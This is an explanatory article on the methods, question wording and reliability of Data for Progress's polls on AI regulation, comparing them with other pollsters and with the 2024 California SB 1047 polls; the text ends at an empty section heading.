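# Data for Progress polls on artificial intelligence: wording, methods and reliability

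## What is Data for Progress, and how does it conduct its AI polls?

Data for Progress (DFP) is a progressive American think tank and polling firm. Sean McElwee co-founded it in 2018, and since 2023 it has polled US voters about artificial intelligence (AI) and how government should regulate it. According to its *Our Mission* page, the group supplies polls, messaging and policy proposals to "progressive causes, campaigns, and candidates". A notice on its website states that the site is paid for by a 501(c)(4), an American tax category for non-profits that may lobby freely and do some election campaigning. On October 30, 2025, DFP named Ryan O'Donnell, a survey methods specialist who had worked on its election polls since 2019, as its next executive director.

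DFP runs some of its polls alone and others with partners, usually advocacy groups with a stake in the subject. In October 2025, for example, it published results on refugee resettlement with Refugees International and on health insurance premiums with Groundwork, an economic policy group. Its partner on AI has been Accountable Tech, which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies. DFP publishes its results for free. *Go monthly for DFP*, a donation appeal, lists providing unbiased assessments of elections and developing effective messages for progressive fights among the group's aims. Staff members writing in The Forge, a magazine for political organisers, see no conflict between these two aims. A DFP questionnaire can therefore contain both plain measurements of opinion and message tests, which are items for finding out which arguments move people.

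### The AI polls

DFP polled on AI in March 2023 and published the results that May. It ran two more surveys in early 2024, shortly after AI-generated sexual images of Taylor Swift had spread on X. Fairclough and Blank report in *Voters Overwhelmingly Believe in Regulating Deepfakes and the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that DFP interviewed 1,231 likely voters from January 31 to February 1 and 1,225 from February 2 to 5. One survey, conducted with Accountable Tech, covered deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) in the 2024 election. In the other, DFP asked about bills on labelling and on sexual deepfakes, and about President Biden's executive order on AI.

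On June 26 and 27, 2024, DFP asked 1,225 likely voters four questions about federal funding for AI research and about lobbying by technology firms. Accountable Tech hosts the full tables, where Data for Progress (2024) also describes its sample. DFP later polled on AI and the economy in December 2025 and February 2026.

All three 2024 polls covered likely voters, meaning people the pollster expects to vote, not all adults. DFP conducted them online, in English only, and finished each within four days. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of US adults by a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, took about a month for each of its two waves, which had 1,330 and 1,320 respondents, about as many as a DFP poll. A short field period captures opinion close to a news event, but it also favours people who are often online and answer invitations immediately.

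### How DFP finds its respondents

Online pollsters use two kinds of panel. For a probability panel, the organisation picks households at random, typically from a list of postal addresses, and then tries to persuade them to join. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, describes its own probability panel in *Technical Overview of the AmeriSpeak Panel* (2025). It follows up with households that do not respond at first, and it has other ways to interview people who lack or avoid the internet. Recruiting this way is slow and expensive, but it gives each household a known chance of selection.

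An opt-in web panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for small rewards, and nobody knows what chance a given American had of ending up in it. Some pollsters run their own panels. YouGov's *Panel methodology* explains that anyone can join its panel, but that YouGov chooses which members to invite to each survey. In 2022, Fischer, DFP's lead survey methodologist, wrote in *How We're Thinking About Polling the Midterms* that DFP instead recruits web respondents through several marketplaces, which are brokers that send people from many panels to whichever survey is open. DFP therefore probably knows less about a respondent's past answers and habits than a company that has had the same person on its panel for years.

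Fischer said that for election polling, DFP also drew random samples from a commercial voter file, a database built on official registration records, and contacted people by text message, phone and post. The notes on the AI polls mention only web panel respondents, so their results do not include these random samples.

The people who come through a marketplace are not a cross-section of voters, so DFP sets quotas, which limit how many people of each type can take a survey. If graduates should make up 36% of a survey of 1,225 people, the survey closes to graduates after about 441 have entered and stays open to others. DFP uses its weighting targets as quotas, so much of the balancing happens before any weighting.

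DFP's system then automatically drops or gives less weight to respondents who rush, miss attention checks, give untruthful answers or show little engagement. Fischer called this screening a delicate balance. A strict filter catches people who take surveys for a living, but it also removes genuine respondents with low incomes or little education, who are already scarce in such samples.

### Raking, with a small example

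Quotas never fill perfectly, so DFP weights the interviews it keeps, counting some respondents more than others. It uses a method called raking, which adjusts the sample to match the electorate on one characteristic at a time. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the previous ones, so DFP repeats the process until the sample matches on every characteristic.

In this invented example, a pollster interviews 100 people, of whom 50 are under 45 and 55 have a college degree. Among voters, 35% are under 45 and 40% have a degree. The pollster first weights everyone under 45 by 0.7 (35 divided by 50) and everyone else by 1.3. This corrects the age split, but the weighted number of graduates is 53.5 instead of 40. The pollster then multiplies graduates' weights by 0.75 and non-graduates' by 1.29. This lowers the under-45 total to 33.8, slightly below its target, and repeating both steps once or twice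 removes the discrepancy.

| Group (invented data) | Interviews | After age step | After education step | Final total | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45, degree | 30 | 21.0 | 15.7 | 16.2 | 0.54 |
| Under 45, no degree | 20 | 14.0 | 18.1 | 18.8 | 0.94 |
| 45 and over, degree | 25 | 32.5 | 24.3 | 23.8 | 0.95 |
| 45 and over, no degree | 25 | 32.5 | 41.9 | 41.2 | 1.65 |

Each older respondent without a degree now counts three times as much as a young graduate. This weighting corrects the sample if those 25 people resemble other older voters without degrees. But if they are unusual, for example because they spend their evenings filling in online surveys, the same calculation gives an unusual group more influence on the results.

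DFP adds three conditions to plain raking. The weights must average 1, stay as close to equal as possible, and fall within an upper and lower bound. The bounds stop a few people from dominating a result, but they can also prevent the sample from matching its targets. In the example, a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 1.5 would make it impossible to hit both targets exactly, so the pollster would have to accept a sample that is still somewhat too young or too educated. Fischer gave no values for DFP's bounds, so an outsider cannot tell how often this happens.

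DFP takes its weighting targets from a model of the expected electorate, which it builds from the voter file, census data and estimates of who will turn out. Other pollsters define likely voters more simply. In one national poll, Marquette Law School counted those who said they were certain to vote in November. In DFP's June 2024 poll, the weighted sample was 68% aged 45 or over, 64% without a college degree and 53% female. In the same sample, 40% identified as Democrats, 36% as Republicans and 24% as independents or supporters of other parties. A different turnout forecast would have changed these shares, and therefore the overall result on any question where the groups disagree.

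### What DFP weights on

DFP's descriptions of its weighting have changed a little over the years. All of them include age, gender, education and race, but the other variables differ.

| Poll or account | Place | Past voting | Also listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer, 2022 midterms | Urbanicity | Vote recall | Survey engagement; combinations of variables |
| Two AI polls, January–February 2024 | Geography | "Voting history" | None |
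| AI poll, June 2024 | Geography | 2020 recalled vote | None |
| Poll on economic and political priorities, August 2025 | Geography | Recalled presidential vote | None |

The last row comes from the method note that Data for Progress (2025) attached to a survey of 1,257 likely voters. Some of these differences may be only in wording, since the later notes are a few lines long and Fischer's account is several paragraphs. The term "voting history" is ambiguous. In a voter file, it means which elections a person voted in, and the file does not record who they voted for. In a web poll, it more likely means what respondents say about their past vote, as specified in the notes from June 2024 onwards.

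Recalled vote is useful because a sample can match the electorate on education and age and still include too many Democrats. But DFP's respondents in June 2024 had to report a choice from three and a half years earlier, and some people misremember or falsely say they backed the winner.

The best public evidence on weighting by past vote comes from Pew Research Center's *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote*. Pew, a non-partisan research organisation, began to weight on the 2024 vote in June 2025, after many polls had underestimated support for Donald Trump in three presidential elections. When it compared estimates with and without the adjustment in its April and June 2025 panel surveys, 182 of 184 moved by one point or less, and the political results that moved became slightly more Republican. Pew warns that the effects may differ in other surveys. They probably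 do in DFP's, because Pew already weighted on party affiliation, which makes much of the same correction, whereas DFP lists no party target in its notes. Pew can also ask most panel members about their vote straight after an election and check official records to see whether they voted, while a pollster that recruits respondents through a marketplace has to rely on their own reports.

### What "±3 points" means

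DFP attaches a margin of error of ±3 percentage points to each of its 2024 AI polls. A margin of error expresses how far a result would typically stray from the truth through the luck of the draw alone. For a simple random sample of n people, at the usual 95% level of confidence, the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share giving a certain answer. The margin is widest at p = 0.5, and pollsters quote that case. With n = 1,225 the square root of n is exactly 35, and the margin comes to 0.98 / 35 = 0.028, or 2.8 points. DFP's note on the June 2024 poll ties its figure to the sample size, which suggests that ±3 is simply this 2.8 rounded up.

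Weighting makes a survey less precise than the formula implies, because the result depends more on who the few heavily weighted people happen to be. The design effect measures this loss of precision. When weights average 1, as DFP's do, a common approximation is the average of the squared weights, which is 1.17 in the invented example above. Multiplying the margin of error by the square root of the design effect corrects for the loss.

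Marquette Law School reports a design effect of 1.2 for a national sample of 1,001 and includes it in the margin of error, which is ±3.4 points instead of the 3.1 given by the simple formula. The same design effect would put DFP's margin at about 3.1 points. With the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey's design effect of 1.67, DFP's margin would be 3.6 points, and its 1,225 interviews would be about as precise as 730 from a simple random sample. DFP doesn't state a design effect in its notes, so its true margin could be anywhere in this range or outside it.

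This matters little for a question that splits 80 to 15, but it matters more for net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against, because a respondent who changes sides moves both numbers. In an evenly divided sample of 1,225, the margin on net support is ±5.6 points even by the simple formula. Estimates for subgroups are also less precise. The June 2024 tables show weighted totals of 443 Republicans, 146 Latino voters and 133 Black voters, for whom the simple margins on a single percentage would be about ±4.7, ±8.1 and ±8.5 points. DFP withholds results for groups of fewer than 50 people, but a group of 50 would have a margin of ±14 points.

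### The error that the margin leaves out

The margin-of-error formula assumes that respondents were selected at random. Members of an opt-in panel chose to join, and if they differ from people who did not, every sample from the panel is off in the same direction. More interviews do not reduce this bias. A survey of 100,000 panel members would have a margin of ±0.3 points but the same bias as a survey of 1,000. Members of a probability panel start with a weight based on their chance of selection. In its 2023 comparison of online samples, Pew Research Center had to start every opt-in respondent at a weight of 1 because that chance was unknown. Correcting the bias then depends on whether the weighting variables capture how panel members differ from other people.

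Pew Research Center's *Weighting Online Opt In Samples* (2018) tested how well weighting corrects bias in opt-in samples. Pew bought more than 30,000 opt-in interviews from three vendors in June and July 2016, weighted them by raking and by two more elaborate methods, and compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality sources such as government surveys. The average bias was 8.4 points before weighting, and no method brought it below 6. The choice of variables made more difference than the choice of technique, and adding political variables to the demographic ones helped. These results support DFP's use of recalled vote, but they also show that a raked opt-in sample can keep most of its original bias.

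Pew's 2023 study compared three opt-in samples with three probability panels. The opt-in samples missed the benchmarks by an average of 5.8 points and the probability panels by 2.6. The opt-in errors were much larger for young and Hispanic adults. The opt-in average is about twice DFP's stated margin of error, but readers can't simply add it to DFP's results. Benchmarks exist for facts such as whether someone receives a government benefit, and no official count shows how many Americans want AI regulated. Vendors also differ in quality, and DFP's quotas and filters may work better or worse than those in Pew's test.

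Part of the problem is that some respondents do not answer in earnest. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020), Pew examined participants who gave nonsensical answers to open questions and found that they tended to approve of whatever the survey asked about. Of these participants, 84% passed an attention check and 87% passed a speed check. DFP screens for inattention, speeding and other signs, but some of these respondents have probably still reached its results. Their answers would tend to inflate support for new laws. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 78% of genuine respondents favour a rule and that one participant in ten says yes to everything. The poll would then show about 80% support. An error of that size matters little for a large majority, but it may distort small gaps between parties or age groups.

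AI has since made the problem harder. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, used a large language model to build a program that fills in surveys while posing as a person with a consistent background. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Westwood reported that the program passed 99.8% of attention checks. He also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to reverse the leader in each of seven national polls before the 2024 election. Those races were close, and a few dozen fakes among 1,225 respondents could not produce an 80% result. The experiment shows that such fakes are possible, but it didn't measure how many are in any panel now. Still, it makes passing an attention check weaker evidence that a respondent is real, more so for DFP's polls of December 2025 and February 2026 than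 for its poll of March 2023.

### DFP's record in elections

Election results offer a rare outside check on a pollster's accuracy. Data for Progress says in *Our Mission* that it ranked among the most accurate pollsters of the 2020 election and had the most accurate polling of the 2021 New York City mayoral primary. A less interested source, Media Bias/Fact Check's *Data for Progress*, cites a rating of 2.7 stars for the organisation's predictive polling, probably on the three-star scale of the former polling site FiveThirtyEight. The same page rates the organisation as left of centre and its factual reporting as high.

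DFP's election record is good evidence that it is competent and does not routinely tilt its election numbers towards its own side. That evidence applies only partly to the AI polls. The election polling Fischer described included random samples from the voter file, which the AI polls do not use. Weighting on recalled vote also helps most when the question is about voting, because a person's last vote predicts their next one very well. It predicts opinions about AI much less well. In the early 2024 poll, for example, the shares of Democrats, independents and Republicans who wanted labels on AI-generated election content were within four points of one another.

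DFP does not list technology use or familiarity with AI among its weighting variables, and this might distort its results on AI questions. People who take online surveys for rewards may well use more technology than other voters and may know AI tools better. Annenberg thought AI use important enough to break down its results by how much respondents use it. DFP's samples could understate the demand for regulation if people who use AI more view it more favorably, or overstate it if they are more alarmed. An accurate forecast of a mayoral primary would not reveal either error.

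Election questions are also unusually easy to ask. The candidates' names are on the ballot, most voters have heard of them, and the pollster has little choice of wording. To ask about an AI bill, a pollster has to describe it first, often to people who have never heard of it.

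## How did the wording of the questions shape the answers?

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, DFP asked voters how much they had heard about it. *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI* (Kacholia) reports that 55% had heard "nothing at all" and only 10% "a lot". Other pollsters got similar answers that month. Change Research (2023) found that 50% of voters had never heard of ChatGPT, and Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 123 Internet Topline* (2023) puts the share of adults who had heard "a lot" at 18%. DFP then asked its respondents for their opinions of ChatGPT and four policies, which means that many respondents formed their opinions during the survey.

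### Opinions formed during the survey

Before asking respondents how they felt about ChatGPT, DFP showed them a preamble about what it can do and what it might mean for different industries. Then 47% described themselves as "concerned" about its effect on their lives, 16% as "scared" and 19% as "indifferent". So 63% were concerned or scared, although only 45% had heard anything about ChatGPT before. At least 18% of the sample must therefore have begun to worry about it while taking the survey, and the real share is probably higher.

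Among voters over 65, 62% had heard nothing and 55% were concerned. Among those aged 18 to 34, 59% had heard at least a little and 32% were concerned. Older people may be warier of new technology, but their answers also depended more on DFP's description. Kacholia's article summarises that description without printing it, so readers can't check whether it gave as much space to benefits as to dangers.

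An opinion of this kind still shows roughly how voters would respond to a first news story with the same content. It is a poor guide to what they will think once opponents have made their case, or to whether they will care about the issue a week later. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults about AI in April 2023 and called for more work to ensure that such questions capture meaningful attitudes and not "pseudo-opinions". In its poll, 51% supported a pause in some AI research and 25% opposed it, but 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

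Pollsters can make newly formed opinions more informative by presenting both sides first. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland gave respondents background on AI's economic promise and its misuse, along with arguments for and against regulation. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals to regulate AI.

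DFP's fairest policy question in March 2023 asked about the pace of AI progress, and 56% wanted the US to slow it down even at the expense of short-term growth and international competitiveness. Mentioning a drawback can change a result substantially. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule. Only 43% favoured it when the question mentioned possible US casualties in the thousands.

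Questions that mention no downside tend to get higher support, especially if respondents only have to agree with a statement. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) covers a 2023 survey in which 71% agreed with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". Only 49% in the same survey thought AI development was too fast, so more than a fifth supported slowing it down even though they hadn't said it was too fast. Pew Research Center notes that people tend to agree with statements, particularly if they have less education or information, and recommends offering a choice between two statements. DFP's 56% comes from a harder question, so it is stronger evidence than the 71%.

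The other three policy results from March 2023 are harder to judge. DFP found net support of +35 for a federal AI agency (+63 among Democrats and +18 among Republicans), but Kacholia does not break this down into support, opposition and "don't know". Answers to this kind of question varied widely at the time. Rethink Priorities found net support of +49 for an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, while Monmouth University had found +14 three months earlier with very similar wording.

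DFP also found that 79% would require companies to disclose the data they use to train influential models. 66% supported antitrust action against major tech companies after DFP told them about the ownership of models like ChatGPT. Kacholia mentions no cost or counterargument for either policy. The antitrust question is close to a message test, because the information favours one answer and DFP reports no result without it.

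### Labels, deepfakes and the Biden administration

Seven Letter's *Artificial Intelligence Public Polling* (2024), a slide deck from a communications firm, reproduces the wording of several DFP questions from early 2024. In the best of these, DFP asked whether AI developers should have to label AI-generated content used to influence an election. Respondents read two statements, identical except for the word "not", and picked the one closer to their view, "even if neither is exactly right". They chose mandatory labels by 83% to 10%. DFP gave no argument for either side, and respondents could reject the rule as easily as accept it.

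The question still had some weaknesses. DFP had just defined deepfakes and asked respondents how concerned they were about deepfakes of candidates, so the danger was fresh in their minds. 
In response, 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned, but mentioning a danger can itself raise concern. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, for example, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. DFP also didn't mention any drawbacks of labels, such as the difficulty of reliably detecting AI content. A more neutral version might have lowered support somewhat, but hardly enough to eliminate the 73-point lead.

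In its other survey that winter, DFP described bills and asked whether respondents supported them. Fairclough and Blank report that at least 80% of each party group wanted creators to disclose that AI-generated media of real people is fake. At least 85% of each group supported the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. Questions like these describe a harm and then a remedy, so opposing the remedy can feel like excusing the harm. The answers are good evidence that voters want something done about sexual deepfakes, but weaker evidence that they would support these particular bills after a debate.

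The same survey covered three parts of President Biden's executive order. DFP introduced them as new actions that "the Biden administration" had taken:

| Action | Support | Oppose | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of AI in critical government sectors | 73% | 15% | 12% |
| Create a national research database for AI | 68% | 16% | 15% |
| Hire more AI specialists across the federal government | 57% | 28% | 15% |

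Naming a president lets respondents answer according to what they think of him. This probably raised support among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans, but the overall figures do not show which effect was larger. Fairclough and Blank report majorities among all voters and among independents, but give no figure for Republicans. Comparing these results with the 83% for labels does not isolate the effect of Biden's name either, because the policies and question formats also differ. But the name was the same for all three actions, so the 16-point gap between risk assessments and hiring must come from the actions themselves.

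A randomized experiment can separate the effect of party from the effect of policy. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, asked each respondent about one congressional candidate with a randomly chosen party and position on AI. They also removed the speakers' names from quotations about AI, so people judged the words alone. DFP could have shown a random half of its sample "the federal government" instead of "the Biden administration".

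Data for Progress and Accountable Tech continued to name politicians in questions about technology policy. Two of their questions in June 2024 named Senator Chuck Schumer. Accountable Tech's *New Poll* (2024) describes a July survey of 1,162 likely voters on whether they would approve of Kamala Harris adopting various rules for technology companies.

### The $32 billion question

In May 2024, a group of senators led by Schumer, then the majority leader, proposed spending $32 billion on AI, the subject of Fortune's *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spend* (2024). On June 26 and 27, Data for Progress asked 1,225 likely voters about this spending:

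| Order | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support or oppose spending nearly $32 billion of "taxpayer money" on AI research and development | 34% support, 60% oppose |
| 2 | Fund AI research only after Congress passes safety laws, or regardless | 73% only after, 18% regardless |
| 3 | Question 1 again, with a sentence on $64 million of lobbying | 25% support, 68% oppose |
| 4 | Effect of such lobbying on trust in legislation | 60% less trust, 8% more, 26% no impact |

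The first question is loaded against the spending. "Taxpayer money" reminds respondents that they are paying, and DFP did not mention any benefit they might get in return. It also gave no period for the $32 billion, which Accountable Tech's *Public Support for AI Consumer Protections* (2024) describes as annual spending. A single phrase can change answers a great deal. Pew notes that Americans are much more willing to expand "assistance to the poor" than "welfare". A few months earlier, 57% of DFP's respondents had supported hiring more federal AI specialists, but DFP had not pointed out that this would also cost taxpayers money. The two proposals differ too much for a strict comparison, but a neutral description of the research funding would probably have met less opposition.

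For the second question, DFP added an argument for one side only. It told respondents that some advocates want taxpayer money to go to "AI companies, like Amazon and Google" only after Congress requires safety guidelines and third-party testing. DFP also now described the research funding as money for companies, and named two of the world's richest. Respondents then had to choose between no funding until such laws pass and funding whether or not they pass.

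Respondents who wanted no federal money for AI at all had no option that matched their view. The closest was "no funding until safety laws pass", and DFP had told respondents to pick the closest option. The 73% who chose it therefore include both people who want safety laws and people who dislike the spending. Because 60% had just opposed the spending, at least 33% of the sample must have opposed it and then chosen this option (73 + 60 − 100). The overlap could be as high as 60%, so between 13% and 40% of the sample chose the option without having opposed the spending.

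Some people may have opposed the spending because no safety laws were in place, and they count as supporters of regulation. DFP could measure the overlap by comparing each person's answers to the first two questions, but its published tables only break the results down by party and demographics. The best sign of real support for the condition comes from graduates. 54% of them opposed the spending, but 74% chose to wait for safety laws, so at least 20% of graduates wanted the condition even though they had not opposed the spending.

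DFP made voters choose between two statements rather than asking whether they agreed with one, but Accountable Tech reports this result as 73% of voters having "agreed with that statement". A reader who doesn't know the other statement can't tell how unattractive it was.

The third question was a message test. DFP described the spending again, added that "Big Tech firms" had spent $64 million on lobbying members of Congress, including Schumer, and asked respondents to answer again, "having read more". Net support fell from −26 to −43. Accountable Tech presents the increase in opposition as voters' reaction to learning about the lobbying.

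Chance can hardly explain the fall, because the same people answered both times, but the cause is less certain. After the first question, respondents had also read about safety testing and about money for Amazon and Google, and either could have made them less keen on the spending. People who answer the same question twice may also stick to their first answer to seem consistent, or change it because they take the phrase "having read more" as a hint that they should. Without a control group that answered twice but never saw the lobbying sentence, nobody can separate these effects.

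DFP also put several messages into one sentence: the industry's name, the sum, the timing just before the proposal, and a leading Democrat, Schumer. Net support fell by 16 points among Republicans, 12 among Democrats and 20 among independents. If Schumer's name had caused most of the drop, it should have been largest among Republicans, though differences this small between subgroups could be chance.

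DFP could have run a cleaner test at no extra cost by asking a random half of the sample the plain question and the other half the version with the lobbying sentence, in both cases before any other question about AI. With about 612 people in each half, the simple margin of error on the difference in support would be about ±5 points, small enough to detect a drop like the one from 34% to 25%.

The fourth question has a different problem, because DFP asked respondents to judge how the lobbying affected their own trust. Toscano and Stone advise taking people's reports of how a candidate's position would shift their vote "with a grain of salt", and the same caution applies here. The 60% who reported less trust were probably expressing a dislike of lobbying in general.

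DFP also asked a plainer question for the same partner. From June 20 to 24, 2024, Data for Progress (2024) asked 1,211 likely voters whether they approved of Big Tech companies including AI features in their products. The term "Big Tech" is unflattering, but DFP offered no argument, and voters split 46% to 45%. Fairclough (2024) put this inconclusive result in the headline, *Likely Voters Are Split on Their Approval of Big Tech Companies*. The article was more selective about Apple's partnership with OpenAI. It mentions that 39% were less likely to buy a new iPhone after hearing of the partnership, but not that 26% were more likely and 35% said it would not affect their decision.

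### What experiments show about wording

In a split-ballot experiment, a pollster randomly splits a sample in half and words the question differently for each half. The halves are otherwise alike, so any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the wording. In January 2002, Pew asked one half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", 33% chose domestic policy and 52% chose the war on terrorism.

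Wording made little difference when YouGov ran a similar experiment on AI. From April 7 to 11, 2023, it asked 1,000 adult citizens about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, randomly assigning each person one of three versions of the question. With no arguments given, 57% supported the pause and 22% opposed it. Support was 61% to 19% when YouGov mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for the pause, and 60% to 20% when it also gave the critics' reply. With only about 330 people per version, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points, but not one as large as Pew's.

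Earlier that month, YouGov had used the second version in a separate poll and found 69% support and 13% opposition. When the experiment used the same words, support was eight points lower. The two polls differed in the questions that came before, their populations and how recently the technology leaders' letter had been in the news. These differences apparently mattered more than the choice among the three wordings.

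Rethink Priorities got its lower figure of 51% that month with a different version of the question, which referred only to "some" technology leaders in favour of the pause and included the view of others who disagreed. Its poll also used a different sample, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

More substantial information can shift opinion on regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that showing some of their 2,142 US participants positive messages about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulation. This makes it more plausible that DFP's lobbying sentence changed some respondents' answers, although we can't tell from it how many.

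The alternative on offer can matter even more than the information. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66% to 21%. Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for banning a local data centre similarly fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from a data centre without AI rules to one with safeguards. The same people answered all versions, so this was not a split-ballot experiment, but the changes are too large to dismiss.

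The 73% support that DFP found for withholding research money until safety laws pass also depends on the alternative offered. The only other choice was to fund research regardless of safety laws. Many respondents might have preferred no funding at all, or funding now while Congress works on the laws. The question about election labels does not have this problem, because the law either requires labels or does not.

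## Are polls run or paid for by advocates misleading?

Accountable Tech, DFP's partner on several AI polls, campaigns for the kind of rules that the polls ask about. Critics of such partnerships say that advocates choose convenient questions, word them to get the answers they want, publish only the results that help, and claim more than the results show. Examples of all four are easy to find. How much these practices mislead varies, and a 2024 fight over a California AI bill offers an unusually good way to estimate it, because both sides polled on the same bill within weeks of each other.

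### Push polls and message tests

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022), a professional body for pollsters, uses the term "push poll" only for telemarketing disguised as research. The callers hide who they are and ask thousands of voters one or a few heavily slanted questions, to change their votes rather than to collect their answers. Politicians often use the term more loosely to dismiss unwelcome surveys.

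DFP's AI polls don't fit this description. DFP gives its name, analyses the answers, and interviews about 1,200 people, within the 400 to 1,500 that AAPOR considers typical of legitimate surveys. Its June 2024 lobbying question was a message test. AAPOR accepts message tests as real research, even when they sound like campaign advertisements, but asks whether they contain false or misleading statements and whether they treat respondents fairly. AAPOR also lists a random sample among the usual signs of a genuine survey, and DFP's web panels are not random samples. But AAPOR first issued the list in 2007, with phone calls in mind, and allows for exceptions.

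*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026) also lets pollsters keep the sponsor's name from respondents if it could bias their answers, but requires them to disclose it when they release the results. They must also publish the exact wording of each question, along with any earlier material likely to have influenced the answers. If a client publicly misstates the facts of a poll, the pollster must publicly correct the error.

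DFP meets much of this standard. For the June 2024 poll, it and Accountable Tech published the full question text and crosstabs, which are tables of results by party, age and other groups. Outsiders needed these to spot the loaded phrases and work out how far the answers overlapped. Kacholia's article on the ChatGPT poll falls short because it omits the text that respondents read first. The current code also allows margins of error for opt-in samples only with a detailed account of the statistical model used. DFP reports ±3 points without such an account, although its AI polls are older than this version of the code.

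### Choosing the questions

An advocate can get a favourable result without slanted wording by asking only about subjects on which the public already agrees with them. In May 2024, a pollster working for a safety group asked California voters whether they trusted technology companies to focus adequately on safety, and 66% did not. That August, a pollster working for business asked likely voters in the state how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80% called it very or somewhat important. Both results may well be right, but a legislator who saw only one would get a one-sided view of public opinion.

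Defenders can reply that every pollster chooses its questions, and that a newspaper chooses the ones likely to make news. Advocates also pay for polls on bills that few others would ask about. These are fair points about any single answer, but a series of polls on one subject can't show how much that subject matters to voters. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic data firm, ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although AI had risen more than any other issue in a year.

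### Wording them to win: the SB 1047 polls

SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest AI models plan and test for catastrophic dangers, and would have let California's attorney general sue those who failed to take proper precautions. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full question. Respondents read that the bill would create a new state agency, that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not implementing orders from "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. The question did not mention safety tests or catastrophes. In the previous question, Bold Decision told respondents that AI could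 create up to 11 million jobs within five years in California, which has about 18 million jobs.

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, had commissioned its own poll in May, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Its wording is just as one-sided. Respondents were told that companies would have to test for systems that could shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons, and then add "reasonable safeguards", with no mention of costs or opponents. The firm drew its sample from the voter file and interviewed people by phone and online, in English and Spanish. This sample is probably better than the web panels in the other California polls, but it doesn't correct for the one-sided wording.

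The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, gave arguments from both sides in its July poll. But AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) shows that the opponents' case included the charge that supporters were "fear mongering", which may have put some respondents off. After critics objected to its polling, AIPI wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. The main question, quoted in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, covers audits, a new state board and lawsuits. It then gives the opponents' argument that the bill could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, followed by the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

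| Dates in 2024 | Pollster and sponsor | Respondents in California | Case presented | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 18–22 | David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely voters | For the bill only | 77% | Not published in the memo |
| July 9 | AIPI | 1,000 residents | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| August 9–12 | Bold Decision, for the Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely voters | Against the bill only | 28% | 46% |
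| September 13–14 | AIPI with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely voters | Both sides, wording agreed with a critic | 62% | 25% |

The jointly written poll is the best available standard for judging the others. Its net support of +37 is close to the +39 in AIPI's own July poll, so AIPI's wording seems to have raised support very little on the main question. The Chamber's poll found net support of −18, 55 points lower than the joint poll. The safety group's poll found 77% support, 15 points above the joint poll's 62%. The 55-point gap is too large to be plausibly explained by the summer's amendments to the bill, the public campaigning over it, or Bold Decision's "neutral" option, which 26% chose.

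AIPI's influence is easier to see in its follow-up question about whose arguments people agreed with more. Only 16% sided with the opponents in July and in early August, compared with 28% when Ball helped write the arguments. An advocate who sums up the other side's case tends to leave out its best points, even when trying to be fair.

Garrison Lovely, who openly sympathized with the bill in his American Prospect article, asked the Chamber about the complaints. Its spokesperson replied that the question came directly from the bill's text and highlighted the financial penalties. But the bill applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model, and few respondents would think of such a company as a small startup. The question therefore fails AAPOR's test for misleading statements. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called it a "push poll question", but it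 was not one by AAPOR's definition, because Bold Decision interviewed an ordinary sample and reported the answers.

DFP presented its question on election labels evenly, but its questions on research funding gave one side's case, as the Chamber's did. If hostile wording can move net support by 55 points, it might erase the 35-point lead DFP found for a federal AI agency, but probably not the 73-point lead for labels. This comparison is rough, because voters may hold firmer views on labels than on a complicated state bill.

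### Publishing only what helps

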